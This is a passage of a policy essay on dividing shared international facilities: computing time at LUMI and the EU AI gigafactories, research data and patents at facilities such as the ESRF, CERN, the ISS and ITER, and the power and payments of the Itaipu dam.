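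Sweden paid about 3.5% of the funding and has a corresponding share of the machine, according to *LUMI Sweden*, a page by the Swedish supercomputing organisation NAISS. As long as Swedish researchers use their full share, Sweden's return ratio cannot fall below 1.0. They can also compete for EuroHPC's half. If they won 6% of that half, they would gain another 3% of the machine, and Sweden's ratio would rise to about 1.9.

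LUMI's partners have this guaranteed minimum because the EU budget pays for the half of the computing time that is awarded by competition. Germany had no such guarantee at the ESRF. The partners' ratios look better than they should, because most of them also pay into the EU budget. Germany is not a LUMI partner, so what it gets from LUMI for its EU contributions depends entirely on how well its researchers compete for time.

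EuroHPC has signed a €387.8 million contract with the French company Bull for LUMI-AI, Helenius announced on 31 August 2026. The machine should start operating in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC will own it, and its partners are Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. Sweden, Belgium, Iceland and Switzerland have shares of LUMI but are not partners in LUMI-AI.

Norway will pay €20.4 million for just over 3% of the machine, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Whether this is a fair price depends on which costs are counted. The whole LUMI-AI programme has a budget of about €612 million, half from EuroHPC and half from the partners. Norway's payment is 3.3% of that, so its return ratio is about 1. The payment is 5.3% of the Bull contract alone, which would lower the ratio to about 0.6. The larger budget seems the better basis because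 a supercomputer needs a building and staff, but a critic could accurately cite the lower ratio.

Norway is still getting capacity it could not easily build itself. Sigma2, which runs the country's supercomputers, expects this 3% to provide more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, Norway's most powerful machine.

### Access in proportion to money

Europe's most powerful AI machine, JUPITER in Germany, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A gigafactory must eventually reach at least 75,000, and EuroHPC estimates that each will need €4–5 billion or more in investment. Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories and sell most of the capacity commercially, while the EU and its member states pay for a part.

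Article 12b of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January, contains the rules for the public part. The EU can pay up to 17% of the investment in computing equipment, or buy access time of equal value. One or more states must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium covers the rest, including all running costs. The EU and each state receive access time in proportion to what they paid.

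Only payments count as contributions. A state can lend EuroHPC some of its own computing hours, mainly for start-ups and small companies, but under Article 12b it gets no credit for them as a contribution in kind. The partners in the International Space Station could have bartered such hours. The EuroHPC rule spares the members an argument about what the hours are worth, but it gives a state little reason to lend them.

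Each state decides who uses its share. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions for the EU's share, which is open to users in the EU and associated countries. Access is free for public bodies, for companies' work under certain EU research programmes, and for innovation by small and fast-growing firms. EuroHPC can also give free computing time to developers of open AI models.

The board must also act if the time that different types of user receive is significantly out of proportion to their demand. If start-ups made 30% of the requests but received 5% of the time, for example, it could reserve some hours for them. Unlike the ESRF's corrections, this rule appears to cover only imbalances between types of user, not between countries. A government whose researchers win little of the EU's time would therefore have a weak claim under it, though it could argue that the provision refers to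 a clause that defines users by where they are based.

### The tender of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The EU and the states will buy access time rather than equipment. They will start paying when a site is ready, at most 18 months after the contract is signed, and continue for five years.

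| | Medium-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for each in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The EU has committed the €1 billion needed for phase 1. The €4 billion for phase 2 depends on its next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

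States had to offer money before they knew where the gigafactories would be. A state that made a commitment has to pay if EuroHPC selects a site there. Otherwise the commitment lapses, but the state can still buy time at a gigafactory elsewhere. A state that offered nothing cannot take part in the joint purchase, according to guidance EuroHPC gave before the tender.

Experts rank the bids on quality, scale and price, and EuroHPC can select only those for which the host state has committed funding. This requirement prevents half-funded projects, but it also means that a strong bid from a country without a budget for the project will lose to a weaker one from a country that has one.

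National budgets have already delayed part of the tender. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies have good reason to submit large tenders late. On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium-scale gigafactories again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that this was to let all member states complete their budget procedures and submit commitments. The deadline for large-scale gigafactories stayed at 3 December.

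### How much capacity the money buys

The tender documents give the example of a large gigafactory where the EU pays €200 million, one state pays €120 million and another pays €80 million. The three therefore divide the purchased time 50/30/20.

To convert this into processors, suppose the €200 million is exactly 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which would then total about €1.18 billion. Suppose also that this total buys 40,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares each buyer's proportional capacity with what the same money would buy at an invented price of €1.50 an hour.

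| Buyer | Payment | Share of purchased time | Proportional capacity | Capacity at €1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | 50% | 6,800 | 3,040 |
| State A | €120 million | 30% | 4,080 | 1,830 |
| State B | €80 million | 20% | 2,720 | 1,220 |
| Left to the operator | | | 26,400 | 33,910 |

The proportional figures are probably too high. The EU's 6,800 processors would provide about 298 million hours over five years, at €0.67 an hour. That price covers only a proportional part of the equipment. The operator also has to pay for electricity, the building, staff and loans, and it will want a profit.

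The public buyers are also paying for software and services on top of bare processors. At a large gigafactory, 60% of their initial time comes with managed software for developing AI, and 40% with ready-to-use models and other services. If the operator charges €1.20 an hour for the first and €1.95 for the second, the average is €1.50, and the EU's money buys fewer than half as many processors. A ministry without AI engineers may be better off with fewer hours and more help, but a university that wants to run its own software will pay for services it doesn't need.

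All three buyers lose capacity at the same rate, so they still divide the purchased time 50/30/20, and each has a return ratio of 1.0 relative to the others. A government that checked only this ratio would not notice that it was receiving less than half the capacity it had expected, so it also needs to compare the price per H100-equivalent hour with commercial offers.

The operator will probably also charge for the wait to be paid, because it has to buy the equipment at the start, while the EU's €200 million arrives over five years. With a cost of capital of 8%, five payments of €40 million at the end of each year are worth only about €160 million on the day the site opens.

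The size of the investment matters because the EU pays €200 million or 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, whichever is lower. If the equipment for 40,000 H100-equivalents cost €2 billion, the EU would pay 10% of the total, and its proportional share of the capacity would fall to 4,000 H100-equivalents. If it cost €1 billion, the EU would pay only €170 million, for a share of 6,800. Nvidia's Rubin processors would provide the same total capacity with only about 5,500 chips. The equipment would then have to cost over €210,000 per chip for the EU to pay the full €200 million, so a bidder using Rubin processors would probably need to install more than the minimum to receive that amount.

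### Prices that follow the market

Bidders commit to their phase 1 prices in advance, so the buyers will pay as much for an hour in the fifth year as in the first, although it will probably be worth much less by then. For phase 2, the contract adjusts the price with two indexes:

new price = old price × (0.8 × I × R + 0.2)

I is the change in producer prices for electronics and energy, and R is the change in what cloud companies charge to rent three leading AI processors, adjusted for performance. Suppose producer prices rise by 10% while rental rates fall by half. The price is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.64, so an hour that cost €1.50 would cost €0.96. If the price followed rental rates alone, it would be €0.75.

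The buyers get most of the benefit when prices fall, but a fifth of the original price is fixed. Rental rates already reflect what cloud companies pay for electricity and equipment, so including producer prices may count some inflation twice. However, the price for a given amount of computing cannot rise above the original offer.

### When equal hours are not equal in value

Training a large AI model takes many processors working together. A training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days uses 7.2 million processor-hours. State B's proportional capacity of 2,720 H100-equivalents gives it almost 24 million processor-hours a year, more than three times what the run needs. But if B can never use more than 2,720 processors at once, the run will take 110 days, even if the smaller group works just as efficiently. A state that bought €10 million of time on the same terms would have 340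 processors and need nearly two and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date.

Members can solve this by concentrating their hours in part of the year. State B's entitlement for a year is equivalent to the whole machine for 25 days, so it could take 10,000 processors for a month and use fewer for the rest of the year. The operator would have to free that many processors at once. Under the tender, it must provide a single large block only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and commercial customers will be using the same machine. A state that wants to train its own large model should therefore negotiate, in addition to its hours, a right to a block of a given size with a maximum wait. The regulation already provides for guaranteed availability and scheduling priority for EU-funded research projects, but only within the EU's part.

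On LUMI, by contrast, no partner has its own hardware. All users submit jobs to a shared queue for the whole machine, and software starts each job when enough processors are free. A researcher from a country with 3.5% of the computing time can therefore use far more than 3.5% of the processors at once, but may have to wait for them.

Large jobs are hard to schedule because the software has to hold free processors idle until enough others finish their work. If 10,000 processors become free at an even rate over 24 hours, each stands idle for 12 hours on average, for a total loss of 120,000 processor-hours. That is less than 2% of the processor-hours in a 30-day training run but half of those in a one-day run. The software can fill some of the idle time with short jobs, but the members still have to decide whether the rest counts against the member that asked for the large block or whether all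 members share it.

The queue's rules also determine who waits. If the software favours small jobs, a member that trains large models may use all its hours over the year but get each result a week late. If it favours large jobs, members with many small projects will wait. Neither delay affects the return ratio, but members can detect both by comparing countries' waiting times for jobs of similar size. LUMI keeps some time for emergencies, such as a pandemic or a threat to national security, and its director can grant this time outside the normal rounds. Members are likely to accept these exceptions if they are rare and the reasons are clear.

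### Sharing several resources at once

A job uses ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and storage as well as GPUs. LUMI allocates GPU-hours, CPU-hours and storage separately. If a country received the same percentage of each, its AI researchers might run out of GPU-hours while its CPU-hours went unused, and another country might have the opposite problem.

Computer scientists have a rule for dividing several resources at once, called dominant resource fairness. A member's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest share of. The rule gives each member the same share of its own dominant resource, even if those resources differ.

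Suppose A and B have paid equally for a machine with 1,000 GPUs and 10,000 cores (the working units of ordinary processors). Each of A's jobs trains a model on 10 GPUs (1% of the total) and 25 cores (0.25%), so A's dominant resource is GPUs. Each of B's jobs runs a simulation on 1 GPU (0.1%) and 100 cores (1%), so B's dominant resource is cores. The software starts jobs so that A's share of the GPUs stays equal to B's share of the cores, until either the GPUs or the cores run out.

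| Rule | A's jobs | B's jobs | GPUs in use | Cores in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything to each | 50 | 50 | 550 | 6,250 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 80 | 80 | 880 | 10,000 |

Each member runs 60% more jobs than it would with a fixed half, because it can use what the other leaves unused. Neither can gain by exaggerating what its jobs need, since a higher stated need makes its share appear to fill up sooner.

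The rule can also account for unequal contributions. If A paid 60% and B 40%, the software would keep A's dominant share at 1.5 times B's. A could then run 93 jobs and B 62, compared with 60 and 40 if each had a fixed portion of every resource.

Dominant resource fairness works less well for setting bills, because it treats 1% of the cores as equal to 1% of the GPUs. If GPUs account for 90% of the machine's cost, then in the example with equal payments, A uses 74% of the machine by value and B uses 15%. B gets more computing than a fixed half of the machine would have given it, but it has paid for a lot of GPUs that mainly A uses. B would have done better to join a cheaper machine with fewer GPUs, or to negotiate a lower contribution at the start.

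The gigafactories avoid the problem by selling a single unit, an hour on an AI processor together with the ordinary processors and other equipment that support it. This makes shares easy to compare. A member whose work depends mainly on ordinary processors would have to buy time on AI processors it hardly uses, so it should probably get its computing time elsewhere.

### What the host gets, and who buys the rest

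State A may pay the same price per hour as a state that hosts nothing and still get more for its money, because hosting brings benefits that a count of hours leaves out. The investment takes place on its territory, and its companies and engineers are well placed to win work and gain experience. Finland, which hosts LUMI-AI, will use the machine's surplus heat to warm homes in Kajaani. The states that fund a gigafactory also sit with the European Commission on a public body that must approve changes in the gigafactory's ownership or strategic purpose.

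Hosting also has drawbacks. A full-scale gigafactory needs at least 120 to 150 megawatts for its computing equipment, which may affect other users of the electricity grid. The host must commit its money before anyone knows whether the site will work, while a state that lost its bid can wait and buy time from whichever gigafactory performs best. A host could reasonably ask later buyers to pay slightly more per hour, although Article 12b's rule of direct proportion gives it little scope to do so.

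At least 26,400 of the 40,000 H100-equivalents in the example go to neither the EU nor the two states. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article by a European policy organisation, points out that the operators may sell this capacity to large American cloud companies, whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. An operator needs big customers to repay its investment, and few European companies buy on that scale. State A could therefore receive the full share it paid for, 4,080 processors, while a foreign company gets 20,000. The operator must screen all users, and the public body must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise security concerns. If the public body refuses too many agreements, the operator may struggle to pay for the machine.

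## Dividing data, inventions and know-how

Sharing data and know-how doesn't use them up, but members still quarrel over them because one member may get the data first, hold the patent on a resulting invention, or have the laboratories and companies to exploit them. Drafters have dealt with this by giving the producer a period of sole use, applying the law of the place where an invention is made, licensing results to every member, and charging users who want secrecy.

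### Sole use, then release

At the ESRF, the team that carries out an experiment has sole access to its data for three years. The ESRF's data policy, in force since January 2024, lets teams renew this embargo if necessary. When the embargo ends, the facility releases the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them if they give credit. The policy also covers publicly funded work on partner-run beamlines, so a country that has built its own beamline does not get a longer embargo than the others.

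The *FAIR data policy* (2023) of the European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron facility in Lund, also sets a three-year embargo, which can be extended by up to three years. The embargo runs from the end of the experiment, so time spent processing the measurements counts against it. ALMA gives astronomers only 12 months, but the period starts when the observatory tells them that checked data are ready. If they ask for raw data early, the period starts then for the whole set of observations, including those not yet made. They can get more time for parental leave, long illness or military service, but not for a sabbatical.

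ALMA also refuses to repeat an observation without a scientific reason. If two teams propose the same observation in the same year, the higher-ranked team usually gets it, although the observatory may consider regional shares when the rankings are close. The losing team cannot see the data until the winner's 12 months of exclusive access end. A European team can therefore lose the telescope time to an East Asian team and have to wait a year for the data, even though the European, American and Japanese partners jointly own all of ALMA's data.

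At all three facilities, the head start belongs to a team, not a country. A French laboratory outside the team waits as long for the data as a laboratory in a country that pays nothing. But a country whose scientists win more beam time gets more head starts, so during the embargo, members divide the data in roughly the same proportions as the beam time.

The experiments at CERN's main accelerator keep their data private for longer. CERN (2020) set the aim of starting public releases within five years of the end of a run, a period of data-taking that usually lasts several years. Three of the experiments have adopted more specific schedules. ATLAS describes its schedule in *CERN Open Data Policy*, Sarpis (2024) describes LHCb's, and *LHC experiments and their Open Data* (Carrera, 2021) describes CMS's.

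| Experiment | First large release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 25% after five years | When the collaboration closes |
| LHCb | 50% after five years | After ten years |
| CMS | 50% after six years | Within ten years |

These are intentions more than guarantees, because an experiment may withhold data that its members are still analysing, and the CMS board must approve every release and can change its size or date. The long wait probably causes little friction between governments, because their scientists work in the same collaborations and see the data at the same time. The wait matters more to a country with no group in the collaboration.

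### What a 12-month head start is worth

Suppose a data set is worth 100 units to a member that can start work on it today, in a field where results lose half their value each year. If A receives the data now and B receives them 12 months later, they are worth 100 to A and 50 to B. In Grieco's formula, B's turning point (the sensitivity to gaps at which it would rather have no deal) is 50 / (100 − 50), or 1. If both received the data on the same day, there would be no gap.

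In general, if results keep a fraction *h* of their value each year and B waits *d* years, B gets:

100 × hᵈ

The table compares this fast-moving field with a slow one, in which results lose only 10% of their value a year.

| B's wait | Value to B, fast field | B's turning point | Value to B, slow field | B's turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71 | 2.4 | 95 | 18.5 |
| 12 months | 50 | 1.0 | 90 | 9.0 |
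| 3 years | 12.5 | 0.14 | 73 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 3 | 0.03 | 59 | 1.4 |

The ESRF applies the same three-year embargo to fossil and battery research, though a delay that long may be harmless for fossil research and close to total exclusion for battery research.

The table assumes that A's work takes nothing away from B, which is too optimistic if the two are racing for a patent. Suppose A alone captures the 50 units that the data lose in the first year, and they then split the other 50 equally. A ends with 75 and B with 25. The gap is the same as before, but B's turning point falls to 0.5.

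A and B will usually share more than one data set, and each will lead on some of them. If they divide machine time 60/40, A might lead on six data sets out of ten and B on four. In the fast field, with a 12-month embargo and no race for patents, A gets 6 × 100 + 4 × 50 = 800 and B gets 4 × 100 + 6 × 50 = 700. B's turning point is then 7, compared with 2 for the hours alone. With a three-year embargo, the totals fall to 650 and 475 and the turning point to 2.7. If neither ever released anything, the totals would be 600 and 400, the same 60/40 split as the hours. The shorter the embargo, the more shared data make up for unequal hours.

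Members can also shorten a rival's lead by publishing what an experiment is about before its results. ESS publishes the team's names, the proposal's title and abstract, and the composition of the sample as soon as it schedules an experiment. ALMA publishes the target and frequencies of an observation once it has archived the data. Other teams can at least prepare, although they also learn what their competitors consider worth measuring.

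### Article 21: whose law applies in orbit

Patents are valid only in particular countries, so the partners in the International Space Station had to agree which country's law would cover work done in orbit. Article 21 of their 1998 agreement, whose English text appears in the Dutch Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), sets the rule. For the purposes of intellectual property law, anything done in a module counts as done in the territory of the state that registered it, so an experiment in Japan's laboratory legally takes place in Japan. ESA registers the European modules but is not a state, so any of its member states in the partnership may treat work in Columbus, the European laboratory, as done on its own territory.

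The article determines which law applies, not who owns the invention. If a Canadian chemist invents a new alloy in Columbus, European patent law governs what happened there, even though Canada took part in the experiment. ESA does not own the invention just because it supplied the module. Ownership depends on the applicable law and on contracts, such as the one between the chemist and her employer.

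This matters more because the partners trade laboratory places. In the earlier example of three laboratories with ten places each, 9.3 of NASA's 19.1 places would be in the European and Japanese laboratories, so almost half would come under foreign patent law. Europe and Japan have all their places in their own laboratories. Canada has no laboratory, so all its places are in those of other partners.

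Other parts of the article prevent predictable quarrels:

- An owner with patents in both Germany and Italy cannot collect damages twice for one infringement in Columbus.
- A licence that is valid in one European partner state is valid in all of them for work in European modules.
- A partner cannot use its secrecy laws to stop a foreign inventor from filing in another partner state, as long as that state can also keep patent applications secret. American law, for instance, can require permission before someone files abroad for an invention made in the United States, but it could not block a French researcher who invented something in NASA's laboratory from filing in France.

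This approach spared the partners from having to divide inventions before anyone had made them. It is less helpful when the work is split between orbit and the ground. A team might grow a crystal in the Columbus module, analyse it in Houston and only then find a use for it, but Article 21 covers only the part that happened in orbit.

The partners were much more guarded about know-how. They have to exchange technical data so that their hardware fits together, but under Article 19 the supplier can mark data as proprietary. The recipient may then use the data only for its duties on the station, so it can learn enough to connect a module but gains no right to build a similar one. It also needs written permission to share the data with anyone except its contractors.

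### A licence for every member: Intelsat and ITER

Intelsat's European members had joined partly to get access to American satellite technology, and a rule that left all knowledge with the contractors would have given them little of it. Under the 1971 operating agreement, companies that did research for Intelsat kept their patents but had to disclose the results to it without further payment. Intelsat could pass the results on to its members and to companies in their countries, which could use them free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with those satellites. Anyone who wanted to use an invention for another purpose, such as a national television satellite, had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner.

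A member with the minimum share of 0.05% had the same right to this information as the United States, but a country without an electronics industry could hardly use it to build an antenna.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, uses a more detailed version of the same idea. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Their 2006 agreement distinguishes generated intellectual property, which arises from work for ITER, from background intellectual property, which a member already had or developed separately. A member that generates an invention owns it, but must license it free to the others for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion, but may charge for these. Similar duties apply to background patents that a member builds into ITER's equipment, while trade secrets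 have stronger protection.

Suppose a Japanese company finds a better way to join superconducting cables while making a magnet for ITER. A public laboratory in Germany can use the method for free in its own fusion research. A Korean company that wants to sell fusion power plants can get a licence but may have to pay. A manufacturer of hospital scanners has no special rights to the method and must negotiate.

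The EU pays about 45% of ITER's construction costs and the other six members pay about 9% each, but all seven get the same licence. India's licence costs the EU nothing unless Indian companies become its competitors, in which case the EU will have helped to finance them.

Licensing also weakens the incentive to contribute the best technology. A company that expects it must license whatever it builds into a shared machine may offer an older design. ESA faced a similar problem with the Orion service module. Sharing the intellectual property for later units made it easier for NASA to do without the hardware that ESA was supplying to pay what it owed.

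### Paying to keep results secret

Some users will not share their data at all. According to ESRF's *Industrial Use*, the facility was meant mainly for academics, and companies could originally use it free if they competed with other users for time and published their results. As the beamlines proved useful, companies became more interested in confidential research. The ESRF now sells them time, and they own the data and need not publish. The data stay under embargo forever unless the company asks to lift it.

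Companies can still choose the free route, but Mitchell puts the delay at six to nine months. In a field where results lose half their value each year, that delay would remove 29% to 41% of the value before a company had measured anything. ESRF's *Our services* describes paid access as by far the more popular choice among industrial users.

In February 2023, the ESRF charged companies from partner countries €450 an hour and other companies €540, or 20% more, according to slides by its own Revol (2023). An eight-hour shift cost €3,600 or €4,320. Spain's ALBA synchrotron charges €544.44 an hour, about the same as the ESRF's higher rate, and technical support is extra, according to CELLS's *Use of beamlines*.

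These prices probably don't cover the average cost, even if they are market prices. The ESRF's budget was about €100 million in 2023. If it delivered as many shifts as in 2010, each cost around €6,800, so the members contributed roughly €3,200 to each shift bought by a company from a partner country and €2,500 to each one bought by an outsider. The surcharge of €720 a shift is far too small to replace the subscription that outsiders' governments don't pay.

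The sale may still be worthwhile. One more shift adds much less than €6,800 to the facility's costs, so income from time that nobody else wanted is nearly all gain. On an oversubscribed beamline, however, the company displaces scientists whose data would have become public after three years, so the members lose both the shift and the data. Charging the average cost would be a better rule for such beamlines, because the lost science is worth at least that much if the members were right to pay for it.

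It is unclear whether the surcharge still exists. ESRF's *Financial arrangements* now offers individual quotations, with discounts for large purchases, and does not mention a surcharge. A company in a member country therefore cannot tell from the published terms whether it pays less than a foreign competitor. Mitchell counts more than 300 clients in 35 countries, while Revol lists 22 partner countries, so at least a dozen of the clients' countries were probably outside the partnership. If there is still a surcharge, a multinational could presumably avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in a member country.

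At the Advanced Light Source (ALS), an American synchrotron, companies pay a fee that recovers the cost of their time and may take title to anything they invent during it, according to ALS's *Proprietary and Non-proprietary Beamtime*. CELLS's *Data policy* (2023) gives paying clients at ALBA exclusive ownership of their data. The members that built the machine get only the fee, and should set it with that in mind.

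### Whether equal access produces equal benefit

The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that giving countries equal access to data does little to equalize the benefits they get from it. A direct test would compare what different countries gain from the same open data.

CERN warns outside scientists that they will lack the "vast amount of tacit knowledge" that its collaborations have built up over decades. It considers the complete raw data from its main accelerator practically unusable outside the collaborations, because analysing them takes detailed knowledge of the detectors and enormous computing resources. Even members generally work with processed versions that the experiments produce centrally. CERN publishes software, simulations and worked examples along with these versions, and suggests that collaborations offer outsiders some form of association. Its argument is convincing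 and applies to any complicated instrument, although CERN has an interest in presenting its own scientists as indispensable.

Some figures are available for the Nordic countries, although they concern beam time, not data. All four countries have access to the ESRF on the same terms. NordForsk counted the papers from their work there that appeared in three leading journals (*Nature*, *Science* and *Physical Review Letters*). The table compares each country's share of these papers with its average share of Nordic use under the consortium's formula.

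| Country | Share of use, 2004–2009 | Papers, 1992–2010 | Share of papers | Share of papers / share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 20.9% | 114 | 28.7% | 1.4 |
| Finland | 14.8% | 43 | 10.8% | 0.7 |
| Norway | 22.1% | 62 | 15.6% | 0.7 |
| Sweden | 42.3% | 178 | 44.8% | 1.1 |

For the same use, Denmark had about twice as many of these papers as Norway. This doesn't prove that Danish groups were twice as good, because the periods differ, papers with authors from two countries may count twice, and Norwegians spent 61% of their 2009 shifts on chemistry, which has other leading journals. The formula gives little weight to partner-run beamlines, so counting Norway's time on them in full would probably lower its ratio further.

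Industry benefited less than science. NordForsk found that Nordic companies used the ESRF less than they could have, and concluded that industrial use grows slowly and depends on close cooperation with universities, for example through joint doctoral projects. A government whose companies lack such cooperation will get little from a free licence or a right to buy beam time.

NordForsk attributed much of the Nordic scientists' success to their early involvement in designing beamlines and to the Nordic staff at the facility. Members that worry about unequal benefits could therefore ask for staff posts, training places and a role in building the instruments. Members will have to divide the posts too, because only one person can hold each post, whereas every member can have a copy of the data.

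## Unused shares, withheld output, and members who join or leave

A member entitled to half of a facility's output may be unable to use it, or its partners may refuse to deliver it. The agreement therefore needs rules for transferring, delivering and cashing out shares, as well as dividing them. The Itaipu dam is the best-documented case in which a member is entitled to far more than it can use.

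### Itaipu: the price of Paraguay's unused half

The Itaipu dam, on the Paraná River between Brazil and Paraguay, can generate 14 gigawatts, far more than Paraguay needs. The two countries own it equally through a joint company, Itaipu Binacional. According to Global Infrastructure Hub's *Itaipu Hydroelectric Dam*, Paraguay could not afford its half of the initial capital, so Brazil lent it the money and guaranteed the construction loans.

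Article XIII of the 1973 founding agreement, *Treaty concerning the hydroelectric utilization of the water resources* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974), divides the power equally between Brazil and Paraguay and gives each the right to acquire whatever the other does not use for its own consumption. The treaty doesn't explicitly oblige Paraguay to offer its surplus to Brazil, but Brazil can claim all of it, so Paraguay cannot sell it to Argentina for a better price.

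*Annex C to the Treaty of Itaipu* (1973) sets out the payment formula. Each year, Itaipu's revenue must equal its costs, which include debt payments, running costs, royalties to both governments and a 12% return on the capital. The two national electricity companies divide these costs according to the generating power each has contracted. When Brazil uses part of Paraguay's half, it pays Itaipu the normal cost of that power plus compensation for Paraguay. Annex C set the compensation at $300 per gigawatt-hour, or 30 cents per megawatt-hour (MWh), with adjustments to preserve its real value.

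By 2009 the compensation had reached $2.81 per MWh, which Paraguay's president, Fernando Lugo, considered far too low. Paraguay wanted to link the price to the value of oil. *Itaipu*, a report by Brazil's lower house (Câmara dos Deputados), records that Brazilian officials called this impossible and pointed out that Brazil had already transferred $5 billion to Paraguay since construction began. In July 2009 Brazil agreed to raise its annual payment from $120 million to $360 million (MercoPress, 2009).

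BNamericas' *The Itaipú case* puts the new compensation at around $9 per MWh, on top of $44 for the power itself. The next table applies this $9 rate to the amounts each country used in 2018 and 2023. The 2023 figures come from Itaipu Binacional's *Relatório Anual 2023*.

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Power delivered (gigawatt-hours) | 95,883 | 83,435 |
| Each country's half | 47,942 | 41,718 |
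| Used by Paraguay | 15,044 | 19,515 |
| Part of its half that Paraguay used | 31% | 47% |
| Passed to Brazil | 32,898 | 22,203 |
| Compensation at $9 per MWh | $296 million | $200 million |

Paraguay receives less compensation as it uses more of its own power. This is reasonable, but a government that has come to rely on the payment will notice the drop. The table also shows how easily the two sides can misunderstand each other if one measures Paraguay's use against all the power and the other measures it against Paraguay's half. In 2018 Paraguay used 16% of all the power, which was 31% of its half. Global Infrastructure Hub wrongly gives Paraguay's use as 15% of its half.

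Paraguay pays nothing for the power it passes on, so the compensation is all gain. Brazil also gains if the same power would cost more elsewhere. If it would cost $60 per MWh elsewhere, the two countries would be dividing the difference between $60 and the cost of power from Itaipu.

| Per MWh passed to Brazil | Cost of power | Paid to Paraguay | Brazil's saving | Paraguay's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
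| Before the 2009 deal | $44 | $2.81 | $13.19 | 18% |
| After the 2009 deal | $44 | $9 | $7 | 56% |
| After repayment of the debt | $13 | $9 | $38 | 19% |

In the last row, the cost of power is assumed to fall by 70%, because Global Infrastructure Hub reports that 70% of the price went towards financing construction. Because the compensation is a fixed amount, nearly all of Paraguay's relative improvement from 2009 disappears once the debt is repaid. Paraguay also pays less for the power it uses itself, but Brazil uses more than three times as much.

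### Why the tariff matters more than the compensation

Itaipu finished paying its construction debt in February 2023. Annex C required a review fifty years after the treaty took effect, which fell in August 2023. It did not set an expiry date, although some accounts, including Fantin (2026), in *Crise paraguaia é novo entrave na renovação do Tratado de Itaipu*, describe the annex as having expired. The treaty remains in force until the two countries agree otherwise, so the old terms continue if the talks fail.

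Brazil wanted a lower tariff for power from the Itaipu dam, and Paraguay wanted more money for its surplus power (Fucuchima and Desantis, 2024, *Brazil heralds Itaipu dam tariff agreement, Paraguay says deal not yet done*). In May 2024 Itaipu's governing council set a tariff of $19.28 a month per kilowatt of contracted power for 2024 to 2026.

This was much more than the dam needed. Itaipu's 2017 budget was $3.3 billion, at a tariff of $22.60, according to company slides available from the Brazilian research centre FGV Energia. If 70% of that budget went to the debt, other costs were about $1 billion. At $19.28, the same contracted power brings in about $2.8 billion, which leaves a surplus of up to $1.8 billion a year. The actual surplus is probably lower because those other costs have risen since 2017.

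Because revenue must equal costs, Itaipu can keep a high tariff only if it spends the surplus and counts the spending as a cost. Much of this money goes to social and environmental projects. If the two countries pay the tariff in proportion to their use in 2023 and share the spending equally, Brazil contributes $77 of every $100 and gets $50 back. A surplus of $1.8 billion would then transfer nearly $500 million a year to Paraguay, more than twice the compensation for its unused power. Intelsat tied ownership to use to avoid this kind of transfer.

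Fantin reports that Brazil sent Paraguay $2.4 billion between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that the compensation is now a fairly small part of what Paraguay receives. Brazilian consumers bear most of the cost. Carlos Faria, head of an energy consumers' association, told Fantin that the tariff includes spending unrelated to producing electricity. In 2024, Itaipu returned $294 million to the Brazilian electricity system to reduce the tariff's effect on bills.

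Brazil and Paraguay can each block what the other wants most. Brazil can refuse to change Annex C, and Paraguay can use its equal vote on Itaipu's governing council to refuse a lower tariff. The 2024 talks produced the outline of a compromise. Brazil's energy ministry announced that the tariff would eventually cover only operating costs and that Paraguay would be allowed to sell its surplus directly on the Brazilian market. Paraguay replied that the deal was not yet done.

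In 2025 Paraguay suspended the talks after accusing Brazil of spying. In 2026 a banking scandal brought down Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña. Itaipu's Paraguayan side had money in the bank involved and went to court to recover it. Brazil's election in October further complicated the talks. Bogarín (2026) reports in *Itaipú* that Pedro Ferreira, a former head of Paraguay's electricity company, warned that the new Brazilian Congress would reject an annex signed with President Lula.

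The two governments have since separated the two issues. They plan to set the tariff by 31 December 2026 and negotiate Annex C during 2027, according to 5Días' *Itaipú definirá su tarifa antes del 31 de diciembre con Brasil*. Paraguay's new president, Pedro Alliana, met Lula in early December. *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan retomar este mes las negociaciones sobre Itaipú* (Ríos and Garay Caballero, 2026) reported that their negotiators are due to discuss both matters in Brasília on 16 December. The 1973 formula still applies more than three years after the review date.

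Separating the issues gives Paraguay's government a predictable budget for 2027 but may weaken its bargaining position. Its consent to a lower tariff is the best thing it can offer in exchange for a better annex, and if it consents in December, it will have less to offer next year.

### Trading flight hours without money

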